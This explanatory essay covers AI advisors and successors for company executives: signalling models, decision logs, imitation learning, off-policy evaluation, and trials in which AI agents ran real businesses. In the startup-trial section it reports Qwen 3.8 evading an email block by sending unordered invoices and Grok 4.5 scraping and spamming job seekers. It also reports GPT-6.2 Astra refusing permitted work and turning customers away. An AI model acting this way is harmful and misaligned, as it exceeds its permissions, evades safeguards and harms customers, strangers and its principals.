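An advisor also changes what a chief executive tells other people. In Ferreira and Li's mathematical model, published by the Financial Markets Group at the London School of Economics, a chief executive finds a possible deal but may be unable to assess it alone. The board can help, but asking for help signals weakness. Executives' knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a newly hired executive has expected knowledge of 1/2. One who has just failed to solve a problem of random difficulty has expected knowledge of only 1/3, so a board that is free to act will replace anyone who asks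 for help.

Shareholders want the executive to ask, so they choose a board that is somewhat reluctant to fire people. Let π be the probability that the board is tough enough to dismiss the executive, B the value the executive places on keeping the job, and w the bonus for success. The board's help succeeds with probability 1 − η, where η reflects the other work that directors neglect while helping. A private AI advisor succeeds with a lower probability, κ. An executive who needs help goes to the board only if

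(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B

The left side combines a better chance of the bonus with a risk of dismissal, while the right side combines a lower chance of the bonus with a safe job. The condition simplifies to πB ≤ (1 − η − κ)w. As AI improves, κ rises and the right side shrinks, so shareholders have to choose a friendlier board to keep the executive sharing information. In one of Ferreira and Li's numerical examples, η is 0.4, B is 0.048 and the executive's cost of finding a deal is 0.02. The best value of π is then 50% without AI and about 28% with an AI whose κ is 0.2.

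Shareholders lose in this case because weak executives stay longer. The executives are no better off, because their pay falls as their jobs become safer. The firm gains if AI instead makes executives better at solving problems themselves, although the board still becomes friendlier. Giving directors their own AI offsets only part of the effect, unless AI improves the board's advice considerably more than the executive's alternatives.

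The model is not based on data, and it assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI. Once that stops being true, the executive has no reason to consult the board. Many chief executives may think this will happen soon. In a poll cited in *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, 94% of 500 chief executives believed that AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors.

A chief executive may tell a private AI advisor about doubts that would never appear in board minutes, and existing records lack this kind of reasoning. But if directors can read the conversation, asking the AI for help reveals as much as asking the board, so under the model the executive has reason to hide those doubts from both. The company could show directors only the recommendations, decisions and results, and withhold the executive's questions. That would protect candor, but directors would know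 less about the person they are supposed to monitor, and a court could still order disclosure.

### Signs of a failing advisor stage

An advisor stage can fail because executives ignore the advice or because they follow it without thinking. If the executive has recorded a first view, numerical decisions can reveal either problem. The weight an executive gives to advice is

weight = (final decision − first view) / (advice − first view)

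Suppose an executive plans to spend $10 million on a product launch, the advisor recommends $14 million, and the executive settles on $11 million. The weight is 0.25, because the executive made $1 million of the $4 million increase that the advisor recommended. Consulting the advisor is a waste of time if the weight is near 0 in every decision, and the advisor is effectively in charge if it is always near 1.

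The best weight for the advice depends on whether the executive or the advisor is more accurate. If their errors are independent and unbiased, with variance E for the executive and A for the advisor, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of E / (E + A). An advisor whose errors have a third of the executive's variance on some kind of decision should get a weight of 0.75 there. A sensible executive will therefore rely heavily on the advisor for, say, sales forecasts, and much less for judging whether two managers can work together. An executive who gives the advice the same weight on every decision probably isn't considering where the advisor is reliable.

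Neglect is also easy to spot in other ways. The executive stops opening the recommendations, consults the advisor only on trivial matters, or gives the same stock reason for every override. Unthinking use is harder to notice because work seems to run smoothly. The executive may approve long recommendations within seconds and start to repeat the advisor's wording when giving reasons. After some months, even the executive's first views may drift toward what the advisor usually recommends, which makes the calculated weight unreliable.

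A high approval rate may simply mean that the advice is good, so the company needs to know whether the executive approves a larger share of good recommendations (a in the earlier formula) than of bad ones (b). It could test this on past decisions with known results, pairing half with sound recommendations and half with flawed ones. An executive who approves 90% of the sound recommendations and 85% of the flawed ones provides almost no check on the advisor, even if they seem to read its advice carefully.

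## Recording joint decisions and training on them

When an executive and an AI advisor work through a decision together, software can save most of the exchange as it happens. The resulting decision log records what the two knew, what the AI advised, what the executive did and what followed. A company can design this log for training from the start, whereas the emails and minutes in old company archives were written for other purposes. It can use the log to train an AI successor that imitates the executive, to correct the advisor's habits, or to estimate how another decision-maker would have done. Each use requires different entries, most of which can't be reconstructed later.

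### What a usable log contains

Suppose a manufacturer's executive and the advisor disagree about whether to close a warehouse. A usable record would look something like this.

| Entry | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The lease and the cost forecast as they stood on March 3 | A successor trains on figures that nobody had at the time |
| Options | Close, keep, or sublet half | Nobody can tell what the executive rejected |
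| Advice | Close, with a 70% chance of saving $2 million a year | The advisor's contribution looks like the executive's |
| Prior view | Keep for another year | Nobody can tell whether the advice changed anything |
| Decision | Sublet half | There is nothing to imitate |
| Reason for override | A nearby customer's manager said at dinner that orders may double | A successor sees only an unexplained refusal |
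| Results | Rent after six months, the customer's orders after two years | Good and bad decisions look alike |

The log needs a copy of the information the executive had when making the decision. If it only links to a cost forecast that the finance team keeps updating, a model trained on the log a year later will be trained on figures the executive never had. The log should also record the advisor's version, because if a company upgrades its model every few months, the log will otherwise mix advice from several systems.

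Reasons for overrides are the hardest entries to find elsewhere, but they need sorting before anyone trains on them. An executive may override the advisor because it lacked a fact, misjudged the facts it had, or pursued a goal the company doesn't share. If the advisor lacked a fact, the company should supply that kind of fact next time, because training the model to avoid its original recommendation would teach it to reject sound reasoning. Training can correct poor judgment, but someone with authority should settle a disagreement about goals before the model is trained on it.

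Executives may also give a reason that isn't the real one, out of tact or because they don't know why they hesitated. A company can test these reasons by checking whether they predict later choices. An executive who kept the warehouse because of one customer's orders should be willing to close a similar warehouse that has no such customer. The advisor could ask the executive about a few invented cases like this every quarter.

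The dates for reviewing a decision's results should be set in advance, so that nobody can pick the month in which the decision looks best. The record should stay open after the first review, since a decision that saves money in six months may cost more than it saved over two years.

Ten executives who each made 300 decisions a year would produce 3,000 records a year. Surge AI's researchers used the same number of example attempts to prepare a model for office work, although each of those attempts contained dozens of steps. If the executives overrode a fifth of the advice, the log would contain 600 reasons for overriding it.

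### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Filling in a log takes executives' time, so a company may prefer software that records work in the background. Meta began doing this in April 2026 with the Model Capability Initiative, a tool installed on its US employees' computers. Reuters reported, citing internal memos, that the tool captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, along with occasional screenshots. According to one memo, Meta's models still had difficulty with basic computer use, such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

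Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a larger aim in a separate memo. Agents would do most of the work while people directed and reviewed them, and the agents would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene", in effect learning from overrides. Zuckerberg gave another reason in a leaked recording quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. He said models learn by watching smart people, and Meta's staff were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire to produce such data.

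The tool collected more than employees first understood. Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported in May that it collected data from more than 200 apps and websites, and captured emails and direct messages that people outside the United States sent to US colleagues. One employee used Anthropic's Claude to analyze the tool's logs and concluded that the tool also recorded web addresses, code changes and copied text, and stored them unencrypted. She wrote that this data was enough to build "a complete behavioral model" of how an office worker does the job. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them.

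When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a work laptop, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta announced the program in the same week that it confirmed plans to lay off about 8,000 people, and some employees feared they were training their replacements. A petition, reproduced in *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, demanded that Meta stop collecting such data to train AI. It had more than 1,600 signatures in May and later passed 1,800.

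Meta made concessions on June 2, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions, as Paul (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*. heise's *After protests* adds that staff could apply for an exemption if they handled sensitive material, worried about their home internet connection or had limited access to power in the field. Meta also said it would summarize activity instead of keeping the exact words people typed, and only a few engineers could see the raw data.

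Twenty days later, Meta announced that it would pause the program. Paul and Singh reported for Reuters that an employee had filed a high-priority security report because everyone at the company could access data from the program. The exposed data included private conversations, full AI prompts and information about employees' performance. It covered 45,000 database tables, according to a security notice seen by WIRED. Meta had no indication that anyone had accessed the data improperly, but Bosworth told staff that the program had not met the standards in its privacy review.

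Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported on September 15 that the program was still suspended two months after it stopped. Meta said it had not permanently canceled the program and that participation would be optional if the program returned. The company has not said how it used the data or whether any model trained on it, so the episode provides no evidence about how well this kind of recording works.

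### What keystrokes miss and what people will let a company record

Keystrokes are most informative about work done by typing and clicking. An executive who approves a $50 million purchase may only click a button marked "Approve", and the recording would be almost the same whether they had spent a month questioning suppliers or trusted a colleague's summary. Screen snapshots and messages add more, and the employee who analyzed Meta's files may be right that a full set would show which document someone opens next and what they copy from it. But a full set, like emails and minutes, would still miss any reasoning the executive never typed.

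Senior people may also be missing from the recordings. According to the Meta petition, executives were selectively allowed to opt out, though no other report confirms this. Executives at any company have good reason to ask for an exemption, since their screens show unannounced deals, salaries and legal advice. A program that exempted them would collect no data about executive work, however much it recorded of other office work.

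The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told Reuters that the United States has no federal limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it. Another law professor, Valerio De Stefano, said European law would probably prohibit a program like Meta's. Excluding European staff doesn't resolve the legal question if the tool captures their messages to American colleagues. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Paul and Sterling that employees chat to do their jobs, and that feeding those chats to an AI model is incompatible with that purpose.

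A decision log would be much smaller than Meta's collection but more sensitive. The record of one appointment might contain a candidate's illness, a rival's confidential offer and an executive's blunt opinion of both. The executive can consent to the recording, but the company would also need to remove the candidate's and the rival's details or get their permission before training, because it can't easily delete something from a model's weights afterward. Meta told employees that it couldn't look up or delete one person's records because it had separated the data from their identities. A company could avoid that problem by keeping the key that links records to people in a separate, closely guarded file.

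Pauses and exemptions protect people but bias the data. An executive who can stop the recording will do so before discussing a dismissal, a lawsuit or a takeover, so a successor would have the least training on the decisions where mistakes do the most harm. The log could at least keep the date and type of each omitted decision, so that the successor's developers know what is missing from its training data.

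### How copying errors compound

The simplest way to train a successor on the log is behavior cloning, in which a model learns to predict what the recorded person did in each situation. Its weakness is that the successor's own mistakes take it into situations the records don't cover. Suppose an agent trained on a careful retailer's decisions orders far too much stock. The retailer never faced a full warehouse and an empty bank account, so the agent has no example of how to recover, and its next decision is more likely to be wrong too.

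Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic bound on this effect. Let T be the number of decisions and ε the probability that the agent departs from the expert's choice in situations the expert reaches. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost, then

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

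The square appears because the agent departs from the expert about εT times, and each departure can spoil all the remaining steps, which may number almost T. Some problems reach this limit. With 300 decisions a year and a departure rate of one in a thousand, the bound is equivalent to 90 ruined decisions in the first year. Over five years it rises to 2,250, which is more than the 1,500 decisions the agent would make, so the bound provides no guarantee over that period.

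If each departure did a fixed amount of harm, the total would grow with εT. For example, if each departure ruined only one decision, there would be 0.3 ruined decisions in the first year and 1.5 over five years.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method Ross and colleagues proposed to get closer to that figure. A developer first trains an agent on the expert's records, then lets the agent act and notes the situations it reaches. The expert states what they would have done in each one. The developer adds these corrections to the earlier records, trains the agent on all of them, and repeats the process. The overstocked retailer now appears in the data, along with an expert's way out. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.*

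The guarantee for DAgger is roughly

J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uεT

Here ε is the agent's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total harm if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If an expert could correct the mistake within a few steps, u is small and the harm grows with εT. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the advantage over plain cloning disappears.

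The value of u depends on the decision. An executive who inherits a bad advertising budget can change it next month, but one who inherits a bad merger may spend years dealing with it. DAgger would therefore help most with decisions that are easy to reverse.

It also requires the agent to act. In the advisor stage a person makes every decision, so the company mostly reaches situations that a person's choices led to. Accepted advice is a partial exception. DAgger allows the expert and the agent to take turns at random while collecting data, and an executive who accepts 70% of recommendations produces a similar mix. But the executive rejects the advice that looks worst rather than choosing at random, so the log will contain examples of recovering from the advisor's plausible mistakes but not from its terrible ones.

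A simulated company could supply the missing situations. The agent would run it, making mistakes, and executives would say what they would do at each point. Correcting a simulated year at five minutes a decision would again take about 25 hours. DAgger needs many rounds, and in theory the number grows roughly in proportion to uT. A company would therefore do better to start with a short task, such as placing twelve monthly stock orders.

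### Whether cloning is as bad as the bound suggests

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that plain cloning can do much better than the classic bound suggests. They analyze cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the ordinary imitation objective for language models. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the gap in expected total reward between expert and agent is at most

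8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

where R is the range of possible total rewards, M is the number of candidate strategies the model could represent, n is the number of complete records, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The number of steps doesn't appear. If only the final result counts, longer tasks need no more records than short ones. If every step adds its own reward, R grows in proportion to the number of steps, and so does the gap, but it no longer grows with the square.

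The proof depends on considering whole records instead of single steps. The agent and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is in charge, and records of the expert alone are enough to estimate it. The classic bound still holds for a given error rate ε. Foster and colleagues' result is about how many records are needed to make disagreements rare enough.

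In experiments by Foster and colleagues, agents learned from recordings of trained programs controlling a simulated walker and playing an Atari game. The performance gap between agent and expert didn't widen as the tasks got longer. Results on text generation were mostly similar but less clear-cut. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under their assumptions, no method with live access to the expert, including DAgger, can beat cloning in general, although such methods can in particular cases.

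One assumption is that the model uses the same parameters at every step, which language models do. Another is that the model can represent the expert's strategy. That fails if an executive's decisions depend on facts the model never receives, such as the conversation at dinner about the customer's orders. Foster and colleagues also found that experts whose decisions vary in the same situation are harder to copy. An executive who decides differently on similar facts, because of mood or information outside the log, will look like this kind of expert. For such an expert, the gap can shrink only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many records instead of twice as many. When every step has its own reward, the number of records needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

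The formula also counts complete records. If a model had only 1,000 candidate strategies and a developer wanted the gap to be at most a tenth of R with 95% confidence, the formula would require about 850 records. If each record were a five-year term as chief executive, that would be more than 4,200 years of work. Real models can represent vastly more than 1,000 strategies, but they also start with a great deal of relevant knowledge, and worst-case bounds usually overstate how much data training needs in practice. The calculation is still a reason to cut the log into shorter, self-contained episodes, such as one contract negotiation or one quarter's pricing.

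### Learning from edits, overrides and hints

Another drawback of cloning a joint log is that if the executive accepted 80% of the advice, a successor trained on the final decisions will mostly learn to repeat the advisor. The new information is mostly in the other 20%, where the log contains both the advisor's proposal and the version the executive preferred. A developer can train on those pairs directly, making the executive's version more probable relative to the advisor's. Edits are more informative than plain rejections because they show both the direction and the size of the disagreement, as when an executive cuts a proposed $14 million launch budget to $11 million.

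Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, trains on this kind of feedback at a large scale. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), on the company's blog, describes using these responses for reinforcement learning. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

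0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by speaking up only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. An executive who makes 300 decisions a year would need over a million years to make that many. The larger obstacle is that an executive's acceptance is a less reliable sign of good advice than a programmer's. A programmer who accepts a bad suggestion often finds out within minutes, when the program fails, but an executive may not find out for years. An advisor rewarded for acceptance would therefore learn to recommend whatever the executive already favors. Rewarding it only when it changes the executive's mind would be no safer, because that rewards persuasion. The company can score advice by its results when they come quickly. For slower decisions, it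 could have other experienced people judge the advisor's proposal and the executive's override without telling them which was which.

That check matters because an override isn't always an improvement. Executives presumably differ in how well they choose among recommendations, as the Kenyan business owners did. A model trained on every override would learn an executive's prejudices along with their expertise.

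A system can also learn from edits without changing its weights. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model infer a written description of what a user wanted from the user's edits to its drafts. Before writing the next draft, the model looked up the descriptions from similar earlier cases. This reduced the editing needed for summaries and emails, although GPT-4 simulated the users. An advantage for a company is that the executive can read and correct a description such as "prefers to keep a second supplier even at a higher price".

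Hints are a further option when the person can say what went wrong. In *Memento No More* (2025), Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues had an agent attempt tasks while people reviewed its mistakes and wrote short corrective hints. The agent did better with the relevant hints in front of it. The researchers then trained it to behave the same way without them. If h is the hint, s the situation and a the action, this training, called context distillation, reduces the difference between two distributions:

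π(a | s, h) and π(a | s)

The first describes what the agent does when it can read the hint, and the second what it does when it can't. After a few rounds, an agent built on the open model Llama 3 outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both strong models at the time, on tasks that required finding information, using tools and answering questions in the right order.

The method suits executives because a hint takes a minute to write and applies to many cases. An executive might write, "Before you recommend closing a plant, check which customers' contracts name it." A developer could run the advisor on a hundred invented closures with that hint and train it on the results, without recording any real ones. But the model has to understand the hint well enough to act on it, so the method doesn't answer Byrnes's objection that notes are useless to a reader who lacks the concepts in them. The method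 is also a poor way to store facts that change. If a hint warns against a supplier that later improves, the company can delete a note in seconds, but removing the warning from the weights would take more training.

### Estimating how a successor would have done

Before giving a successor any authority, a company would like to know how it would have performed on the decisions already in the log. Off-policy evaluation attempts this by estimating one decision-maker's results from records of another's decisions. The basic method gives more weight to records in which the person did what the agent would have done. If μ(a | s) is the probability that the executive takes action a in situation s, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent does, and Rᵢ is the result of record i, the estimate is

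V = (1/n) × Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ

where the weight wᵢ is the product, over all the steps in the record, of π(a | s) / μ(a | s).

This works well for a single decision. Suppose the executive raised prices in 100 of 400 similar cases, and the agent would always raise them. Each price rise gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, and every other case gets 0. If the price rises earned an average of $3,000 each, the estimate for the agent is (1/400) × 100 × 4 × $3,000, or $3,000 per case.

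This method fails on long sequences. Suppose the agent has a definite choice at each of 20 steps, and the executive had a 50% chance of making the same choice each time. The probability that a record matches the agent's choices at all 20 steps is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A company with 1,000 such records would have about one chance in a thousand of finding a single match. If it did find one, that record would have a weight of about a million, and the estimate would be about 1,000 times that record's result.

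Records match the agent's choices far more often when the executive tends to agree with it. If the executive had a 90% chance of making the agent's choice at each step, about one record in eight would match over 20 steps, but only about one in 50 trillion would match over a year of 300 decisions. A company can therefore use the records to evaluate a successor over short episodes, or one that departs from the executive only occasionally, but not one that runs the whole firm in a new way.

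A prediction of each result can reduce the noise. Let q(s, a) be a model's forecast of the result of action a, and q(s, π) its forecast for whatever the agent would do. For single decisions, the "doubly robust" estimate is

V = (1/n) × Σᵢ [q(sᵢ, π) + wᵢ(Rᵢ − q(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

A doubly robust estimate starts from the forecast and uses the log only to correct the forecast's errors, so a large weight multiplies a small error instead of a whole result. The estimate is right on average if either the forecasts or the probabilities of the executive's choices are right. But nobody knows those probabilities, so a developer has to estimate them from the same log.

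### Facts that never reach the log

Both cloning and off-policy evaluation can fail badly when the executive acts on information missing from the log. Suppose a company has 200 customers that look identical in the log. Half are close to leaving, and the executive learns which ones from phone calls with the sales staff. The executive offers discounts mainly to those customers.

| | Close to leaving | Not close to leaving |
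|---|---|---|
| Offered a discount | 90 customers, 54 stayed | 10 customers, 9 stayed |
| Offered nothing | 10 customers, 4 stayed | 90 customers, 72 stayed |

Discounts helped both groups. They raised the share who stayed from 40% to 60% among customers close to leaving, and from 80% to 90% among the rest. But the log doesn't separate the groups. In the log, 63% of customers with a discount stayed, compared with 76% of those without, so discounts appear to drive customers away. Off-policy evaluation would repeat this error, predicting that 63% would stay if everyone got a discount and 76% if nobody did. The true figures are 75% and 60%.

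A cloned successor would make a different mistake. It would learn that the executive gave discounts to half of these customers but couldn't distinguish that half from the rest, so it would choose at random. About 67.5% of customers would stay, compared with 69.5% under the executive. The loss is small here because discounts also help the customers who don't need them. It would be much larger if the missing fact were that a takeover target had falsified its accounts.

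The best remedy is to record the hidden fact in the log. The entry for override reasons captures some of these facts, but executives also act on private information when they accept advice, so they should record for every decision whether anything absent from the papers affected it. Analysts can also calculate how strong a hidden fact's influence would have to be to reverse a conclusion. If a weak influence would be enough, the company shouldn't rely on that conclusion.

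Randomizing minor choices removes the problem for those choices. If the company gave discounts to a random half of its customers, the phone calls would no longer affect who got a discount, and comparing the two halves would show the true 15-point benefit. Detecting that benefit reliably would take about 150 customers in each half.

### Options that nobody chose

The log contains results only for the options that someone took. If an executive never enters a country without a local partner, then μ is zero for entering alone, the weight has zero in its denominator, and even a very large log cannot be used to learn how entering alone would have turned out. A forecasting model will still produce an estimate for that option, based on situations that may have little in common with it. As in a flawed simulator, an agent that seeks the highest score will favor the options that the model overrates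 most, and the model's errors are largest where there are no results to correct them.

One response is to keep the agent's choices close to those in the log. A developer can penalize the agent for choosing options that the executive rarely took, or have it refer such cases to a person. This limits the damage, but it also prevents the agent from improving much on the executive.

Randomization can safely widen the range of recorded choices when little is at stake. Suppose a retailer picks at random between two promotions in 20% of cases and lets its manager choose in the rest. Each promotion then has at least a 10% chance of being chosen in every case, so no weight in a single-decision evaluation can exceed 10. If the worse promotion earns $500 less and the manager would always have picked the better one, randomizing costs an average of $50 per case. It costs almost nothing if the retailer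 randomizes only when the manager has no clear preference. The software should record the exact probabilities when it makes the choice, so that nobody has to estimate them later.

Few people would accept a coin toss to decide who loses a job, whether to recall a dangerous product or whether to sell a division. A company can test some decisions of this kind on a smaller scale first, such as by opening one shop in a new country without a partner. The pilot shows how that shop does, but it may not show how local rivals would respond to a larger expansion, because they may ignore a single shop.

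## Testing agents in real businesses

A developer can also test an agent by having it run a very small company. Since early 2025, researchers have put agents in charge of office vending machines, a shop, a café and a series of online startups, all with real money. They used general models without training them to run a business, so the trials test how well ordinary training transfers to that work.

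### Project Vend

The AI developer Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup behind Vending-Bench, started with a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. In *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius, which used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves for an hourly fee and, without the agent knowing, also played the wholesaler.

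The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into discounts and free goods, and it sold a batch of novelty metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, saying it would keep the request in mind. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

The second phase went better, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on that phase, describes newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5), customer-tracking software, and payment links that collected money before an order went out. Claudius still had to check with a person before it bought anything. It also opened machines in New York and London.

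It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models, because the instructions and tools changed too. The customers, all Anthropic employees, had also begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic gives much of the credit to requiring the agent to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Prices went up and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

Adding a chief executive helped much less. Anthropic put a second agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it denied. The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. A company that used another copy of the same model to supervise an AI executive would probably have the same trouble.

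People also had to stop the agents from making bad deals. Both agents were ready to agree in advance on a price for a large January purchase of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could do much better with the office machine (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's reports include no human shopkeeper for comparison. In the simulated vending business, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

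### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs' next agent, Luna, managed human employees at Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 with a three-year lease and $100,000. Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was instructed to make a profit. It had a corporate card, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras, and it chose the stock, prices, opening hours and staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them a job after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

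KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna expected to be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After five months the account was down to $61,000, according to the news outlet Nasha Niva, which cited Time. The balance fell by about $7,800 a month on average, although some of the money went into opening and stocking the shop.

In August, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, Time, 2026) described the shop's first dismissal. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, so an Andon Labs employee told it to look the policy up. Luna first recommended a formal warning and changed this to dismissal only after more prompting, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the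 recommendation and carried it out. Nasha Niva reported that Petersson admitted the question put to Luna was leading.

So the episode is poor evidence that an AI boss would be ruthless. Luna had spent months on its own giving warnings and arranging extra training, and Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. The episode also shows how hard it is to keep people out of such a trial. Andon Labs says it overrules the agent only when a decision is illegal or unethical, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, but it stepped in here because the agent was doing nothing.

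Luna did not delegate well either. When two doctors visited in June, Luna was offline, and the employee on duty couldn't take payment because nobody had authorized them to. The doctors spent about two weeks arranging their purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken. A new human manager might make the same mistake, but staff would probably point it out the same day. Luna's relations with its staff may have made that less likely, since Ynetnews reports that other workers called being managed by an AI "nauseating and disgusting".

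Sales at Andon Market are also an unreliable measure of Luna's ability, because the shop is famous for being run by an AI. Curious visitors may buy a candle there that they would not buy from an ordinary shop. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs.

The same caution applies to Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona received a lease, a budget and full operating authority. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the café's first two weeks, when novelty would matter most. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas told Mona that eggs would probably explode in the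 high-speed oven it suggested. Mona could search for recipes online but depended on the staff to know what would work in that kitchen.

### Startups with no customers

In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent ran an existing iPhone app with 61 users, with no staff and little human help. It had 24 hours and $350 to grow the business as much as possible. It made some sensible changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise, while websites' bot detectors kept blocking it.

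As the deadline approached, the agent set up a $99.50 campaign that paid 50 testers to try the app and encouraged them to buy it. This would have raised the user count and the sales figures without finding anyone who wanted the product. It also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. The app ended the day with 66 users and no new revenue, and the agent's cash had fallen by exactly the price of the campaign. (The $447 loss in the title presumably includes computing costs.)

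The longer trial, in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. None earned anything from a customer. Together they spent about $360 on purchases, and running them cost about $2,800.

Two agents caused harm. Qwen 3.8 offered to audit strangers' software, and when its email provider blocked its messages, it got around the block by using a payment company to send 50 invoices worth $12,350 for work that nobody had ordered. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a public forum and repeatedly emailed them offers to rewrite their résumés. Staff at Bottleneck Labs had to stop both agents and cancel the invoices.

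Most of the others did very little. Almost every agent paused itself most of the time, and one, running on a model called Muse, paused for more than 40 hours straight. Across all seven businesses, ads appeared 76 times and 11 real people visited.

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), has the most businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies, with $1,000 per company. The agents thought of the ideas, built websites, bought advertising and served real customers. They launched the companies on November 30, 2026, and had 77 hours to make as much profit as they could.

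In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) explains that each business had a bank account, a debit card, card payments, a web browser and email, and that its agent could start other agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited messages, which ruled out the kind of spam seen in Bottleneck Labs' trial. Agents also had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

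All 15 companies lost money. The average loss per company was $89 for Astra, $203 for Fable and $256 for Neon. The table is sorted from the smallest loss to the largest.

| Company | Model | Sales | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhibit Volume | Astra | 0 | $18 |
| Shack Atlas | Astra | 0 | $30 |
| Nolan Drawing Office | Astra | 0 | $64 |
| Jolly Take | Astra | 0 | $81 |
| Tacky & Bright | Fable | 0 | $95 |
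| Translated by Tomorrow | Fable | 1 | $104 |
| Pine & Crew | Neon | 0 | $130 |
| Rescheck Desk | Fable | 4 | $134 |
| Santa Picked Up | Fable | 4 | $177 |
| Gathered Portrait | Astra | 0 | $254 |
| ClearLoad | Neon | 1 | $265 |
| Hearthwish | Neon | 0 | $273 |
| Giltpost | Neon | 0 | $303 |
| DayRun Print | Neon | 0 | $311 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | Fable | 2 | $503 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. It filed 21 requests for human help, although the trial was supposed to run without it. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, Andon Labs says Astra concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, and attributes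 this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

Astra's pessimism was justified by the benchmark's score, since an agent that left its $1,000 unspent would have beaten all three models. But a new business usually has to spend money to find out what sells, and a score taken after 77 hours includes that spending as a loss but leaves out the value of what the agent learned. Fable found that builders would pay for reports showing that a design meets energy rules, and it took in $316 from four sales. Another week of the trial might have been worth much more to Fable than to Astra.

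Fable earned $697.91 in revenue but lost $1,013 overall, so it must have spent about $1,711. All its sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something. Eleven sales at that rate imply about 650 clicks, each of which cost at most $2.64 and brought in $1.08 on average. At the same prices, Fable would have broken even if about 4.2% of clicks had led to a sale.

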